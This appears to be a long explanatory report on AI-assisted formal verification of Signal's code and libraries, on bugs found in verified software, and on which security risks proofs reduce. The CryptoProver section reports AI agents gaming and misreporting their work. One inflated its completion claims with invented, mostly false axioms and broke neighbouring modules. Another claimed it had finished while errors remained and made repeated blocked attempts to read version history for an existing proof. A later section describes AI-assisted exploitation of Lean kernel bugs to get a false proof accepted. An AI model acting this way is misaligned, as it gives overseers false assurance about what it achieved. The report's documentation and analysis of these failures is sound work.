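Slides by the Beneficial AI Foundation describe Stage 1A as work on the design, in which the team writes abstract models of the protocol and the attacker and states the security properties. This stage covers PQXDH, the older Double Ratchet, and SPQR, the post-quantum component. Before the launch, de Moura described a plan for the code in which Aeneas translates the Rust into Lean and AI helps prove the translation correct, as it did for lean-zip.

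The advantage of using Lean for both the design proof and the code proof is that both theorems can refer to the same definition, and the kernel checks that they fit together. Specialized tools for analysing protocols have their own languages, so when the design proof uses one, somebody usually has to compare its model with the specification in the code proof.

Signal Shot's public documents describe plans more than results. The foundation's slides list the project's stages under "Next Steps", and the Lean FRO's June presentation gives the aim, partners and tools. Signal Shot therefore can't yet be compared with the other two efforts on what it has proved.

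Some of Signal's Rust code already had machine-checked proofs. According to Cryspen's *Helping Secure Signal's Post-Quantum Transition*, these proofs cover the core of the SPQR code and are checked automatically whenever Signal's engineers change it. The check raises an error if a change breaks an expected condition, which might, for example, make the program crash. The proven properties are modest compared with Signal Shot's aims, but Signal's engineers can maintain the proofs as part of their normal work.

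### The Curve25519 proof

In *An AI Approach to Verified Production Cryptographic Libraries*, Sun, Fong and colleagues (2026) describe a system called CryptoProver. It verified curve25519-dalek, a Rust library that Signal uses for elliptic-curve arithmetic, but not the Signal protocol itself. They report that CryptoProver did in 11.4 hours, for $466.99, what had taken three people five months.

The curve lets two people agree on a secret over a public network. They choose secret numbers a and b, and send each other the points aG and bG, where G is a fixed public point. Each can then compute abG, but an eavesdropper can't feasibly do so. The arithmetic is modulo p = 2²⁵⁵ − 19. Such numbers don't fit in one machine word, so the library stores each of them in several. Write value(x) for the number that the words x represent. A typical theorem is then

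value(add(x, y)) = (value(x) + value(y)) mod p.

Theorems like this one support the contracts of the functions that other programs call.

The Beneficial AI Foundation had already published a proof of the library in Verus. Sun and colleagues gave Claude Fable 5 the Rust code without the proofs or the intermediate specifications, and it had to write new ones. People supplied:

- the contracts of the library's public functions;
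- the definitions that the contracts use, and a trusted library of arithmetic facts, including 48 axioms;
- the list of modules to prove, and the order in which to prove them.

Verus accepted the finished proof of the whole library, with the Rust code unchanged. The older Opus 4.8 also succeeded, taking 62.3 hours and costing $856.55.

The comparison with five months is misleading, as Sun and colleagues acknowledge. The 11.4 hours began after people had supplied everything on the list, and the five months is calendar time, not hours worked. Sun and colleagues also developed their prompts and safeguards on the same library, so CryptoProver might do worse on an unfamiliar one.

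The agent had no access to the published proof, though parts of it could have been in Fable 5's training data. The agent probably didn't just reproduce that proof, since 108 of the 196 proof functions it wrote have no counterpart in the human version. In a further experiment, with no earlier proof to reproduce, CryptoProver verified a Rust implementation of the ChaCha20 cipher in 15 minutes for $4.14, after people had turned the published standard into a formal specification. The proof covers the portable code but not the faster versions that use special processor instructions.

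An early version of CryptoProver reported that it had proved 97.1% of the Curve25519 library, after a run that took 52 hours and cost $1,452. An audit found that 11 of the proofs relied on axioms the agent had invented, ten of which were false. According to one, any string of bytes is the compressed form of any point on the curve. Five other proofs broke neighbouring modules. The instructions prohibited both inventing axioms and breaking other modules, but no program enforced this. The agent never broke the rule against changing the specification, which was the only rule enforced automatically.

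Sun and colleagues then wrote automatic checks for the other rules. They also reran the same model from scratch on the 11 fabricated cases, and it proved corrected versions of all of them for $45. The model had therefore been capable of the proofs but had been able to skip them. Fable 5, running in an ordinary coding agent without CryptoProver's checks and tools, also reported that it had finished the library, after spending $1,117 and leaving seven errors. The sandbox blocked all 38 of its logged attempts to look through the version history, which might have contained an old proof.

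The finished proof establishes that the library computes what its contracts require, but not that the curve is hard to break or that calculation times reveal nothing about a secret key. Two of the researchers, Sun and Clark Barrett, are also affiliated with &Truth, the verification company mentioned in the first section, so they have some commercial interest in the result.

### AlphaProof Code

DeepMind announced AlphaProof Code on 10 November 2026. The technical paper, by Chaudhuri, Ferraiuolo and colleagues (2026), reports proofs of handshake secrecy, authentication, forward secrecy and post-compromise security for compiled libsignal code. The proofs cover PQXDH and the Triple Ratchet. The work took four weeks, and Tom's Hardware's *Google DeepMind AI engineers conjure mathematical proof of Signal's encryption protocol* gives the main stages:

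1. Agents wrote a Lean model of AArch64, the 64-bit instruction set of Arm processors, which most phones use.
2. People and agents turned Signal's security goals into Lean specifications.
3. Other agents, running Gemini 4 Carbon, wrote the proofs.
4. Agents audited the result and flagged 1% of the codebase for people to review.

The processor model says what each instruction does to the machine's registers and memory. For example, an instruction that adds registers X1 and X2 and stores the result in X0 should produce

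X0′ = (X1 + X2) mod 2⁶⁴

and leave the other general registers alone. The model also describes how a Linux process runs and how it makes requests to the operating system. Appel's foundational proof-carrying code had a similar model of the Sparc processor, for the same reason: the proof is then about the instructions themselves, and the compiler no longer has to be right.

The security proofs come in two kinds, symbolic and computational. A symbolic proof treats encryption as a perfect box that nobody can open without the key. A computational proof treats messages as strings of bits and the attacker as any program that runs for a reasonable time. It typically shows that

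Pr[A breaks the protocol] ≤ q · Pr[B breaks a primitive] + ε.

Here a primitive is a basic building block such as a cipher, B is an attacker constructed from A, q depends on how much the protocol is used, and ε is negligible. So anyone who could break the protocol could also break one of its building blocks. This kind of proof is more realistic than a symbolic one, but usually much harder to produce.

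The complete development has about 6.5 million lines of Lean proof. Tom's Hardware says that 1.2 million concern the reasoning behind the protocol and 5.3 million connect it to the machine instructions, so about four-fifths of the proof comes from working on compiled code. The one-line description on the web page of the official announcement, *Formal Verification of Signal’s Protocol with Gemini* by Kohli and Chaudhuri (2026), gives "over three million lines". Accounts of the announcement itself give over six million, and it's unclear where the lower figure comes from.

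Lean's kernel checks the proofs, so their length matters less than that of the specifications and processor model they rest on, which people have to trust. These total 26,000 lines, a tiny fraction of the whole but about three times the length of seL4's C code. *DeepMind AlphaProof Code* (Ganglani, 2026) reports that experts reviewed every specification before the proof work began. The CLEVER audit is a reason to want more than one team to read the specifications.

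ETV Bharat reports that people needed to look again at only the flagged 1% because Lean had checked the rest. But Lean can't check whether a definition matches what Signal's designers meant, and agents chose which parts to flag. If the agents overlooked a bad definition, only the earlier review of the specifications could catch it.

Chaudhuri and colleagues say that most of their effort went into specifications, and that once proofs are easy to produce, "the hard question is what to prove." They also call writing specifications for real code "a stress test for the literature", presumably because published accounts of the protocol simplify details that the code has to handle. Amazon's AuthV2 team similarly kept finding errors in their specification long after the code met it.

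### What the proofs leave out

According to EconoTimes' *Google DeepMind Uses AlphaProof Code to Verify a Compiled Signal Harness* (2026), the machine code comes from a small test program that uses libsignal to set up one-to-one sessions and exchange messages. It doesn't include all of libsignal, let alone the Signal app. It also ran on Linux, so the proofs don't apply directly to the versions people install on their phones. The theorems would still hold if someone added code to the app that copied each message before encryption.

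Ganglani adds that DeepMind didn't check for crashes or memory leaks (memory that a program fails to release). Leaving these out is reasonable for a proof about secrecy, since a crash usually doesn't reveal secrets. But a user who relies on Signal in an emergency might care a lot about crashes.

According to Libnanews, the proofs also treat the low-level cryptographic components as contracts and assumptions. They assume both that the code for each component computes the right function and that the function is hard to break. People can prove the first, as Sun and colleagues did for Curve25519, but nobody knows how to prove the second for any of the ciphers in common use. The secrecy of Signal's handshake is meant to withstand quantum computers, but its authentication still depends on an older assumption that a large quantum computer would defeat.

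CryptoProver's result could therefore fill part of the gap in AlphaProof Code's, but the two can't yet be combined. CryptoProver produced a Verus proof about Rust source code, while DeepMind's contracts are in Lean and describe machine code. Someone would still have to show that the contracts agree and that the compiler preserved the Rust code's behaviour.

It's also hard to say how much labour AI saved. UA.News' *Google DeepMind formally verifies part of Signal protocol*, citing Ars Technica, reports that earlier work on verifying parts of Signal's code made the analysis faster and that DeepMind hasn't disclosed what the project cost. Four weeks is calendar time, so it doesn't account for the number of people or the amount of computing. These figures aren't enough to estimate how much verification a given budget would buy.

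### Source code or machine code

| | Signal Shot | CryptoProver | AlphaProof Code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Target | Signal protocol and its Rust code | Curve25519 library | One-to-one messaging in libsignal |
| Form of the code | Rust, translated into Lean | Rust | AArch64 machine code |
| Properties | Security of the design, correctness of the code | Functions meet their contracts | Secrecy, authentication, forward secrecy, post-compromise security |
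| Checker | Lean's kernel | Verus and its SMT solver | Lean's kernel |
| Trusted besides the specification and checker | Aeneas, Rust compiler, processor | Rust compiler, processor, 48 axioms | Processor model, assumptions about primitives |
| Time and cost | Not finished | 11.4 hours, $467, after human preparation | Four weeks, cost undisclosed |

Compilers can introduce security problems that aren't in the source code. Suppose a program overwrites the old secret c₄ with zeros before it releases the memory. An optimizing compiler may remove this step to save time, because nothing reads the zeros. Programmers have ways to prevent this, but a proof about the source code wouldn't reveal that they had forgotten to use them. A proof about the machine code can reveal the problem, provided it assumes that someone who steals the phone can read everything left in memory.

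Compiling the library to machine code also puts all of it into one form. Unsafe Rust, which Aeneas can't translate, becomes ordinary instructions, as does any C or assembly code that the library calls.

The disadvantage is that the proof applies to only one compiled program. A new compiler version can change thousands of instructions even if the source stays the same, and a program compiled for iPhones will differ from the Linux one. Each time, somebody has to repair or regenerate the part of the proof about instructions. AI agents might do this cheaply, as they did for many changes to CompCert, but an app updated every few weeks would need them to succeed nearly every time.

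A proof about source code usually still holds when the compiler or phone changes. Engineers also learn more when it fails, because it refers to functions they wrote. A source-level proof is therefore probably more useful to Signal's engineers from day to day, while a machine-code proof is better evidence about a particular release. Signal could have both, and the protocol-level proofs could be used with either.

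### The two reintroduced bugs

DeepMind's proofs that Signal's code is insecure with either of two old bugs put back are a test of the specifications.

A security theorem is a claim that no possible run of the program breaks the property. To refute it, the agents had to prove that at least one run does. The specifications therefore rule out these two bugs, so they aren't so weak that every program meets them.

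The test has three limitations. DeepMind chose the bugs, so the specifications could have been written with them in mind. Two bugs also cover few of the many ways messaging code can go wrong. And if the trusted assumptions contradicted each other, anything could be proved from them, including that the correct version is secure and the altered one is not.

A tougher test would have outsiders plant the bugs without telling DeepMind which versions they had altered. Some of the bugs could break the protocol in ways no specification mentions, to find out what the specifications miss. DeepMind's agents found no new vulnerabilities in the code they verified, so the evidence doesn't include any unplanned discoveries.

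### Whether it was the first

DeepMind makes two versions of the claim. Kohli and Chaudhuri say that nobody had formally verified the implementation of a widely deployed protocol like this before, "by any method, with or without AI". The technical paper makes the narrower claim that its proofs are the first to connect protocol-level security to the unmodified code of a widely used implementation.

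LibSignal*, a 2019 verified implementation of the Signal protocol for web applications, is a counterexample to the broader claim. But its designers wrote it from scratch in a language made for verification, and it isn't the code inside the Signal app. The broader claim is true only if "the implementation" means the one that people already use. The narrower claim is explicitly limited to that implementation, so LibSignal* doesn't contradict it.

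*AutoTam* (2026) cites other work that came close. A 2017 study by Kobeissi, Bhargavan and Blanchet used both symbolic and computational methods on messaging protocols and their implementations. A 2022 paper presents a library of verified implementations of Noise, a family of protocols for secure connections.

Verifying machine code wasn't new either. Nasrabadi (2025) presents CryptoBap, a framework that verifies security properties directly on the machine code of protocol implementations, including code for Arm processors. An earlier paper on CryptoBap had applied it to WireGuard, a widely used protocol for private networks, so CryptoBap is the most serious challenge even to the narrower claim. But CryptoBap extracts a model of the protocol from the machine code and passes it to separate protocol-analysis tools, whereas DeepMind's proof covers every step from the instructions to the security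 theorem in Lean, and one small kernel checks all of it. Such a proof appears to be new for a protocol as complicated as Signal's.

### Independent review

DeepMind has published the Lean code, so other people can check the proofs with the kernel. This would settle whether the proofs are valid, but it wouldn't show that the 26,000 trusted lines are correct.

The early reactions don't settle that either. Signal's chief technology officer, Ehren Kret, welcomed the result and said that earlier verification had covered smaller portions of the code. He knows the software well, but his company benefits from the result. Ganglani, who has no stated connection with the project, calls the result "a claim worth verifying, not trusting on sight". He usefully questions what the proofs cover, but his article isn't a line-by-line review by a cryptographer.

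Signal Shot could provide much of the missing review. Its first stage requires definitions of the attacker and the security properties, which DeepMind also had to define. If the Signal Shot team wrote their definitions without looking at DeepMind's, trying to prove the two sets equivalent would expose many of the mistakes in both, as it did in the CLEVER audit. The teams would have to take some care to keep their work separate, because De Moura, Barrett, Chaudhuri and Kohli all sit on the steering committee of CSLib, the Lean library for computer science that Signal Shot plans to use.

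## Bugs found in verified software

Outsiders have examined several older verified systems by reading the trusted parts and attacking the running programs. They found many bugs, nearly all outside the parts that the proofs covered. DeepMind's proofs still need the same kind of examination.

### Random programs against CompCert

Yang, Chen and colleagues (2011) tested eleven compilers, including the verified compiler CompCert, in *Finding and Understanding Bugs in C Compilers*. Their tool, Csmith, generates random C programs that end by printing a checksum of their variables. They compiled each program with several compilers, ran the results and compared the checksums. A compiler whose checksum differed from the rest was probably wrong. It was difficult to generate programs with only one correct output, because the C standard leaves 191 kinds of behaviour undefined, such as overflowing a signed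 integer, and compilers can legitimately treat them differently.

In three years they reported more than 325 bugs. Every compiler crashed on some valid programs and silently produced wrong machine code for others. CompCert had six wrong-code bugs in its front end, which nobody had verified. One affected a function that returns the value of

−1 <= (1 && x).

In C, `1 && x` is a signed integer equal to 0 or 1, so the comparison is true and the function should return 1. CompCert's version returned 0, as if both sides were unsigned, which would turn −1 into the largest possible number.

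Two more bugs arose because CompCert's description of the PowerPC processor set no limit on the numbers in a 16-bit instruction field. The compiler produced an instruction with −44,432 in that field, which can't hold anything below −32,768, and the proof didn't rule it out. Here the assembler, the program that encodes the instructions, caught the mistake. DeepMind's proofs about Signal depend on the same kind of description for Arm processors.

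Yang and colleagues spent about six CPU-years testing CompCert with Csmith and found no bugs in its optimizing stages, though they found such bugs in every other compiler they tested. This is some of the best evidence that verification works, because Csmith had found wrong-code bugs in each commercial compiler within hours. But Csmith's programs contain no floating-point numbers, strings or recursion, so the testing didn't cover how CompCert handles them. Partly in response to the bug reports, CompCert's main developer extended the proof to more of the front end.

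### Sixteen bugs in three distributed systems

In a distributed system, several servers keep copies of the same data so that the service survives if one crashes. The protocols that keep the copies consistent are easy to get wrong. Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues (2017), in *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems*, examined three research prototypes with machine-checked proofs: IronFleet, written in Dafny, and Verdi and Chapar, both in Rocq. They read the code and specifications, ran the servers while a tool duplicated packets and interrupted disk writes, and checked whether a bug in one system also occurred in the others.

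They found 16 bugs. Eleven were in what they call the shim layer, mostly unverified code that connects the proved program to the network and the disk. Nine of the eleven made servers crash or hang. These are typical:

- Verdi's server assumed that one read from the network would return a whole request. When only part had arrived, the server crashed.
- After every 1,000 events, Verdi saved a snapshot of its data, but it erased the old snapshot before the new one was safely on disk. A crash in between lost the data.
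- Verdi separated commands with line breaks but didn't check for line breaks inside a client's input, so a client could slip extra commands into a request.

One of the eleven bugs was in code that Rocq had generated from a verified function. The function calls itself once for each log entry that a server has missed, and with more than 500,000 entries it ran out of stack memory. Verdi's proof covers what the function returns but not how much memory it uses.

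Two bugs were in specifications. IronFleet's server correctly ignores duplicate messages, but its specification doesn't require it to. Fonseca and colleagues disabled this feature by changing seven lines, and Dafny still accepted the program. If the servers held bank accounts, the altered version could make one deposit twice. IronFleet's developers replied that they had known about this and that the application could remove duplicates itself, so whether it counts as a bug depends on what users expect. The other specification bug was an always-true assertion in one of Chapar's example programs.

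The remaining three bugs were in IronFleet's verification tools. Two of them could make the tools report that an incorrect program had passed verification, if a library was incompatible or the tools were interrupted at the wrong moment. Both faults were outside the SMT solver, but they would have given a user the same false assurance as a solver bug.

Fonseca and colleagues searched for more than eight months and found no protocol errors in the verified systems, though they looked specifically for them. They also found no shim-layer bugs in IronFleet, which had the fewest unverified components. The known bugs they studied in mature unverified systems included many protocol errors. Antithesis, which tests distributed systems, has also found bugs in unverified programs that implement Raft, the protocol Verdi uses, even though Raft has a formal specification. The comparison slightly favors the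 verified systems, since mature systems presumably have far more users to run into their bugs.

### Fuzzing lean-zip

Fuzzing means running a program on a huge number of strange inputs to look for bugs. kirancodes.me's *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* describes using a Claude agent to fuzz lean-zip, a compression library that Claude had written and verified in Lean. The blogger first removed the theorems and documentation so that the agent wouldn't find out that the code was verified and give up. The agent ran 16 fuzzers for about 19 hours, for a total of 105,823,818 executions. It also wrote 48 malicious files itself, modelled on past attacks on zlib.

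It found two bugs. The first was in Lean's runtime, the C++ code that every compiled Lean program relies on for jobs such as allocating memory. To make an array of n bytes, the runtime reserves n + 24 bytes, the extra 24 being for a header. A 64-bit machine calculates this sum modulo 2⁶⁴, so if n = 2⁶⁴ − 1, then

n + 24 ≡ 23 (mod 2⁶⁴).

The runtime therefore reserves 23 bytes, and the program then tries to read up to n bytes into them. This can overwrite neighbouring memory, which is one of the most dangerous kinds of bug. A 156-byte ZIP file with a stated compressed size of 2⁶⁴ − 1 bytes triggers the bug. When the post was published, every version of Lean 4 was affected and a fix was pending.

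The second bug was in lean-zip's archive reader, which uses the size stated in a ZIP file without checking it. A tiny file with a stated size of several exabytes (billions of gigabytes) makes the program run out of memory and stop. The ordinary `unzip` program first compares the stated size with the real size of the file. Lean-zip's proofs cover compression and decompression, but nobody had proved anything about the archive reader.

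The fuzzers found no memory errors in the Lean application code itself. Lean checks that array accesses are in bounds and manages memory automatically, even in programs with no theorems, so much of the credit the blogger gives to verification belongs to the language. The tools the agent used mostly detect crashes and memory errors, so the experiment is weaker evidence about the round-trip theorem, which concerns whether the output is correct.

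### The dispute over Cryspen's libraries

Cryspen, whose proofs cover part of Signal's post-quantum code, maintains the cryptographic libraries libcrux and hpke-rs. In early 2026 the security firm Symbolic Software published a series of attacks on them. Its researcher Nadim Kobeissi and Cryspen's chief scientist, Karthikeyan Bhargavan, had worked together on the 2017 study of messaging protocols mentioned in the previous section. Both companies sell expertise in cryptographic software, so neither is neutral.

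In *Verification Theatre*, Kobeissi (2026) counts 13 vulnerabilities, nine of them in unverified code. One, a byte-order mistake, caused decryption failures in Signal's post-quantum ratchet. Another was in a 32-bit counter that supplies nonces, numbers that an encryption scheme must never use twice with the same key. After about 4.3 billion messages, the counter returns to zero without an error and the nonces repeat, which can let an attacker read messages. Few sessions would last that long, but a simple check would prevent the problem.

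Bhargavan (2026), in *The strengths and limits of formal verification*, replied that bugs in verified libraries turn up in the unverified wrappers and platform-specific code. He wrote, "So far, no bugs have been found in the verified code". HACL*, an older verified library that Firefox and Linux use, has 245,000 lines of verified code in F*, a language designed for verification. He reported that in nine years, its developers twice found errors in the specifications, while users more often found bugs in the 1,800 lines of unverified C that support it. He also accepted that Cryspen needed to describe its guarantees more precisely, and began revising the documentation.

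In Symbolic Software's *We Found Bugs in Cryspen's Verified Code*, the company answered with three errors in the formal part of libcrux. All three concern ML-KEM, a standard for agreeing on keys that should resist quantum computers. One step of ML-KEM expands a d-bit number y into a number below q = 3,329. The standard's formula, with the result rounded down, is

(q·y + 2^(d−1)) / 2^d.

Adding half the divisor first makes the division round to the nearest whole number. Cryspen's specification added 1,664 instead, which is the right constant for the reverse step, where the divisor is q. For d = 4 and y = 1, the standard gives 208 and the specification gives 312. (Symbolic Software says the two disagree on every input, which is an exaggeration. For d = 11 they agree on 0 and on 1.)

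The second error was also in the specification, which left out a conversion between two ways of writing a polynomial. The Rust code was correct in both cases, so anyone who had tried to complete the proof should have got stuck and found the mistake.

The third was a lemma stating that certain 12-bit numbers, which range from 0 to 4,095, always fit in a single bit. F* would have rejected it, but the build system skipped the proofs in slow modules by default, and Symbolic Software found no automatic process that turned them on. Cryspen's documentation listed the module as fully verified, but a comment in the file gave its status as "Lax", meaning that F* had not fully checked the proof. These findings are hard to reconcile with Bhargavan's earlier post, which says that Cryspen accepts a change only if all the code passes verification.

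Bhargavan's claim holds if "verified code" means code whose proofs F* has actually checked, because Symbolic Software's three examples were all in proofs that the default build skipped. But customers relying on the documentation couldn't easily tell which code that was. Symbolic Software's *The Verification Facade* (2026) raised the company's count to 16 vulnerabilities in six projects and added false axioms to the list of causes. It also says that Cryspen closed Symbolic Software's proposed fixes, blocked the company's account and later adopted the fixes. Bhargavan's post doesn't discuss this.

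### The false disproof of the Collatz conjecture

The Collatz conjecture is that you always reach 1 if you start with any positive whole number and repeatedly halve it when it is even, or triple it and add 1 when it is odd. On 25 July 2026, Ramana Kumar published an invalid Lean proof, made with the help of AI, that the conjecture is false. Lean's kernel accepted the proof only because the proof exploited a bug in the kernel. An independent checker, nanoda, also accepted it.

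*Postmortem for Lean kernel soundness bug #14576*, posted by skybrian on the forum Tildes, quotes de Moura's account of the bug. Lean lets people define new data types, and the kernel checks each definition. When a definition uses one type inside another, such as a tree whose branches are a list of trees, the kernel builds a temporary type to help with the check. If none of a type's data depended on one of its parameters, that parameter disappeared from the temporary type, so the kernel never checked the expression supplied for it. Someone could supply a nonsensical expression and use it to prove False, and therefore anything else.

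A user would be very unlikely to hit this bug by accident, because Lean's front end, which reads ordinary source files, rejects such a definition. An attacker has to write a program that sends the definition straight to the kernel. But an AI prover might try this, and according to Lean's release notes (2026), the attack works even against comparator, the strict procedure for proofs from untrusted authors.

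Nanoda did check the neglected parameter, but it had a different bug in how it checked expressions that extract one field from a record. The false proof contained an expression that the kernel never checked and that nanoda wrongly accepted. Nanoda's bug had been reported and fixed about a week before the kernel's, so an up-to-date copy of nanoda would have rejected the proof. Kumar thinks the timing was a coincidence, though he can't rule out that the AI model had seen the report about nanoda. Joachim Breitner, who reviewed the fix, suggests that both bugs were found at about the same time because models had become good enough to find them.

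Kiran Gopinathan reduced the false disproof to a short proof of False and reported it on 28 July. The developers posted a fix an hour later and released a corrected version the same day. That is very fast, but the bug was one of several. Lean (2026) had released a fix for another kernel bug six days earlier, and Lean (2026) fixed more in August:

| Fix released | What went wrong | Would another checker help? |
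|---|---|---|
| 22 July | Kernel missed an invalid variable in a definition | Not needed: comparator was unaffected |
| 28 July | Kernel didn't check an unused parameter | Yes, with a current nanoda; Lean4Lean had the same bug |
| 21 August | Kernel's answer to "are these equal?" depended on earlier questions | Yes, nanoda |
| 21 August | Kernel misjudged whether an expression was a proposition | Nanoda accepted the false proof too; Lean4Lean probably would not |
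| 21 August | A counter in the runtime could overflow and corrupt memory | Yes, nanoda |
| 21 August | Old versions of an arithmetic library could give wrong results | Yes, any checker that doesn't use the library |

AI models helped people find or exploit all four kernel bugs. Patrick Hulin used GPT-5.6 Sol for the first, and Daniel Selsam of OpenAI used the company's internal models on the two in August. Lean isn't unusual in having such bugs. People have found them in Isabelle and many other proof assistants, according to *Why is it all in the kernel?*, Machine Logic's blog post about the Collatz case.

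### Independent checkers and other defences

The main defence is to check each proof with several kernels written by different people. In its presentations, the Lean FRO lists kernels in C++, Rust and Lean, and invites anybody to write another. Developers can compare them in the Lean Kernel Arena, which runs many checkers on the same collection of valid and invalid proofs. In a recent round, the nanoda checker rejected all 97 invalid proofs, though the arena counts any crash by nanoda as a rejection. The result is reassuring, but it mostly shows that nobody has reintroduced an old bug. The Collatz exploit is now one of the tests.

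Checking a proof with several kernels helps only if they fail on different proofs. De Moura takes the Collatz case as evidence that this method still works, because the exploit needed two unrelated bugs. The August bug about propositions is a better argument against relying on it, because both the official kernel and nanoda accepted the same false proof. Yang and colleagues never saw two unrelated compilers give the same wrong answer, which they attribute to the compilers' different internal designs. But Lean kernels all implement the same rules, and their programmers sometimes copy from one another. Lean4Lean had the July bug because its code for data types was ported from the official kernel.

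People now need these checkers for proofs that are too long to read. Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results* describes a claimed proof of the Riemann hypothesis, announced in November 2026, with about 17 million lines of Lean. The article says a bug in one version of the kernel is unlikely to be in another. That is probably true of most bugs, but an AI system searching for a way to satisfy two checkers only has to find one bug that they share.

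An axiom audit uses Lean's command for listing a theorem's axioms. It exposes a `sorry` or an invented assumption but doesn't help when the kernel has a bug. According to Lean Kernel Arena's *Test "nested-unused-param"*, the July bug led to a proof of False that used no axioms. Users in the Lean community's *Zulip Chat Archive* (2023) had already discussed a trick that made the command report no axioms for a theorem that depended on a falsehood.

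The most ambitious defence is to verify the checker. Lean4Lean, which Broekhoff (2025) covers in a talk, is a Lean checker written in Lean so that its developers can prove it correct. Completing a proof about the part of the code with the July bug ought to have exposed the missing check. The proof would still depend on a correct statement of Lean's rules. Lean4Lean also runs on the ordinary Lean runtime, which had the array bug that fuzzing lean-zip exposed and the counter bug fixed in August. Using a verified checker alongside an unrelated one in another language would therefore be safer than using either alone.

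### Where the faults were, and why there is no bug rate

| Software | Unverified code | Specification or hardware model | Checker, or proofs nobody ran | Runtime and libraries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CompCert | 6 | 2 | – | – |
| Three distributed systems | 10 | 2 | 3 | 1 |
| lean-zip | 1 | – | – | 1 |
| Cryspen's libraries | 9 | 2 | 1 | – |
| Lean, July and August 2026 | – | – | 4 | 2 |

The table leaves out a handful of crashes in CompCert, whose location Yang and colleagues don't give. The Cryspen row combines Kobeissi's count for unverified code with the three errors described above.

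Nobody in these cases found a program that broke a specification after a working checker had accepted the proof. In theory that can't happen if the rest of the trusted base is right, but the confirmation is still welcome because it comes from people who were trying hard to find a counterexample. Most of the bugs in finished software were in ordinary code next to the verified part. Fonseca and colleagues say that this connecting code is usually only a few hundred lines, a tiny fraction of the trusted base, so testers can concentrate on it. If AI makes proofs much easier to produce, developers can also shrink the unverified part, as CompCert's developer did.

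The pattern partly reflects where people looked. Fonseca and colleagues excluded bugs in the operating system, the hardware and the core of the verifier. Specifications may also contain more errors than the table shows, because a weak specification doesn't make a program crash. The audits of benchmark specifications looked for such errors directly and found far more.

None of this gives a rate, such as the number of bugs per thousand lines of verified code. The testers chose which systems to examine and spent anywhere from a weekend to three years on each. Their counts include both a missing check that nobody had exploited and a bug that lost data. People who test verified software and find nothing are less likely to write about it. Bhargavan's history of HACL* comes closest to a rate, with two specification errors in nine years, but it counts only errors that somebody noticed.

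Fuzzing results include the number of runs, which would be enough to bound the failure rate if the runs were independent. If each of N independent runs has probability p of failing, the chance of seeing no failures is (1 − p)^N, which falls below 5% once p is greater than about 3/N. With lean-zip's 105.8 million runs, that would put the failure rate of the verified code below about 3 in 100 million. But fuzzers don't choose inputs independently, and a failure rate for random inputs doesn't apply to attackers, who choose theirs deliberately. For example, the overflow in Lean's runtime happens for only 24 of the 2⁶⁴ possible array sizes. A size chosen at random would trigger it about once in 8 × 10¹⁷ attempts, but an attacker who knows about it can trigger it with a single file.

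## Which security and AI risks verified code can reduce

An attacker who can't find a bug may still steal a password, trick an employee, or get in through a misconfigured server. How much verified code improves security therefore depends on which kinds of bugs attackers use and how often.

### How attackers get in

The telecoms company Verizon publishes a yearly study of data breaches, and the latest edition covers November 2024 to October 2025. For the first time in the study's 19 years, the most common way into a system was to exploit a software vulnerability (Help Net Security, *Verizon DBIR*, 2026). This was how 31% of breaches started, up from 20% the year before (Infosecurity Magazine, *Verizon DBIR*). Abuse of credentials such as passwords started 13% (Underhill, *2026 Verizon DBIR*, 2026).

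Those figures cover only the first step of an attack. Credential abuse occurred at some stage in 39% of breaches, and 62% involved a human element, according to CIS's *Cybersecurity Hygiene Reinforced by the 2026 Verizon DBIR*. DomainTools reports that in the previous year's DBIR, the largest parts of the human element were credential abuse (32%), social actions such as phishing (23%) and errors (14%). These categories overlap.

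So flawless code could have stopped at most about 31% of breaches at the first step. The real gain would be much smaller, because a proof only helps if somebody has verified the software under attack and the specification rules out the flaw. Suppose, purely for illustration, that verified products replaced the ones behind a fifth of these breaches, and that their specifications ruled out three-quarters of the flaws. Then

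0.31 × 0.2 × 0.75 ≈ 0.05,

or about 5% of all breaches, and some of those attackers would have found another way in.

AI systems have become much better at finding bugs since October 2025, so the share may have risen. Verizon's researchers attribute the rise to 31% mainly to slow patching rather than AI, according to CPO Magazine's *Verizon 2026 DBIR*. Verified software should need fewer security patches, which would help organizations that are slow to install them. But those organizations would probably also be slow to replace an old product with a verified one.

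| Cause | What a proof about the code can do | Other measures |
|---|---|---|
| Memory errors | Rule them out | Memory-safe languages |
| Logic errors, such as a missing permission check | Rule out those the specification covers | Testing and review |
| Wrong settings | Little, unless the proof covers the settings too | Safe defaults, automatic checks |
| Stolen credentials | Little, because the thief's login looks valid | Hardware keys, narrower permissions |
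| Deception of people | Nothing directly | A second person's approval |

### Memory errors and the Rust alternative

A memory-safe language such as Rust prevents most memory errors with far less work than a proof. The best figures come from Android, where Google has been writing more and more of its new code in Rust. Memory errors fell from 76% of Android's vulnerabilities in 2019 to 24% in 2024, compared with an industry norm of 70% (Google, 2024). The share fell below 20% in 2025, according to *Rust in Android* (Vander Stoep, 2025).

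Vander Stoep also compares the languages directly. Android has about 5 million lines of Rust, in which Google has found one potential memory-safety vulnerability, a buffer overflow in an image library that it fixed before release. That is 0.2 per million lines, compared with about 1,000 per million for Android's C and C++ code. A rate based on one flaw is imprecise, but even the upper end of a standard 95% confidence interval, about 1.1 per million lines, is about 900 times lower than the C and C++ rate. The comparison favours Rust somewhat, because people have had less time to find bugs in the newer code.

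Rust also seems to save time. Changes to Rust code spend about 25% less time in review than changes to C++, and developers roll back medium and large Rust changes about a quarter as often. Vander Stoep compared changes of similar size by overlapping groups of developers, but the comparison was not randomized, and a new Rust component may be easier to work on than an old C++ one. Even so, the benefits of a proof have to be weighed against those of using Rust, which may require no extra work overall.

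Rust does much less to prevent other kinds of flaw, so proofs have more to add there than on memory errors. Android had 223 memory-safety vulnerabilities in 2019, according to The Hacker News (2025), and Google projected 36 for 2024. Combined with the percentages above, these figures imply that the total number of vulnerabilities fell from about 293 to 150, while the number unrelated to memory safety rose from about 70 to 114. The calculation is rough, and the rise could reflect a bigger system or more people looking for bugs.

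Developers can combine safe Rust with formal verification. Runtime Verification, a company that sells formal verification, used Aeneas and Lean to check Rust code in Binder, the part of Android that passes messages between apps. Safe Rust code can still panic (stop abruptly), but the company proved that Binder's code for unpacking incoming data never does, whatever an app sends.

Automatic analysis is another option that takes little effort. *The HACMS program* (Fisher, Launchbury and Richards, 2017) describes Facebook's Infer, which checks each change to the company's apps in under ten minutes. It is that fast because it looks only for simple faults, such as using a pointer that points to nothing.

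### DARPA's drone and helicopter

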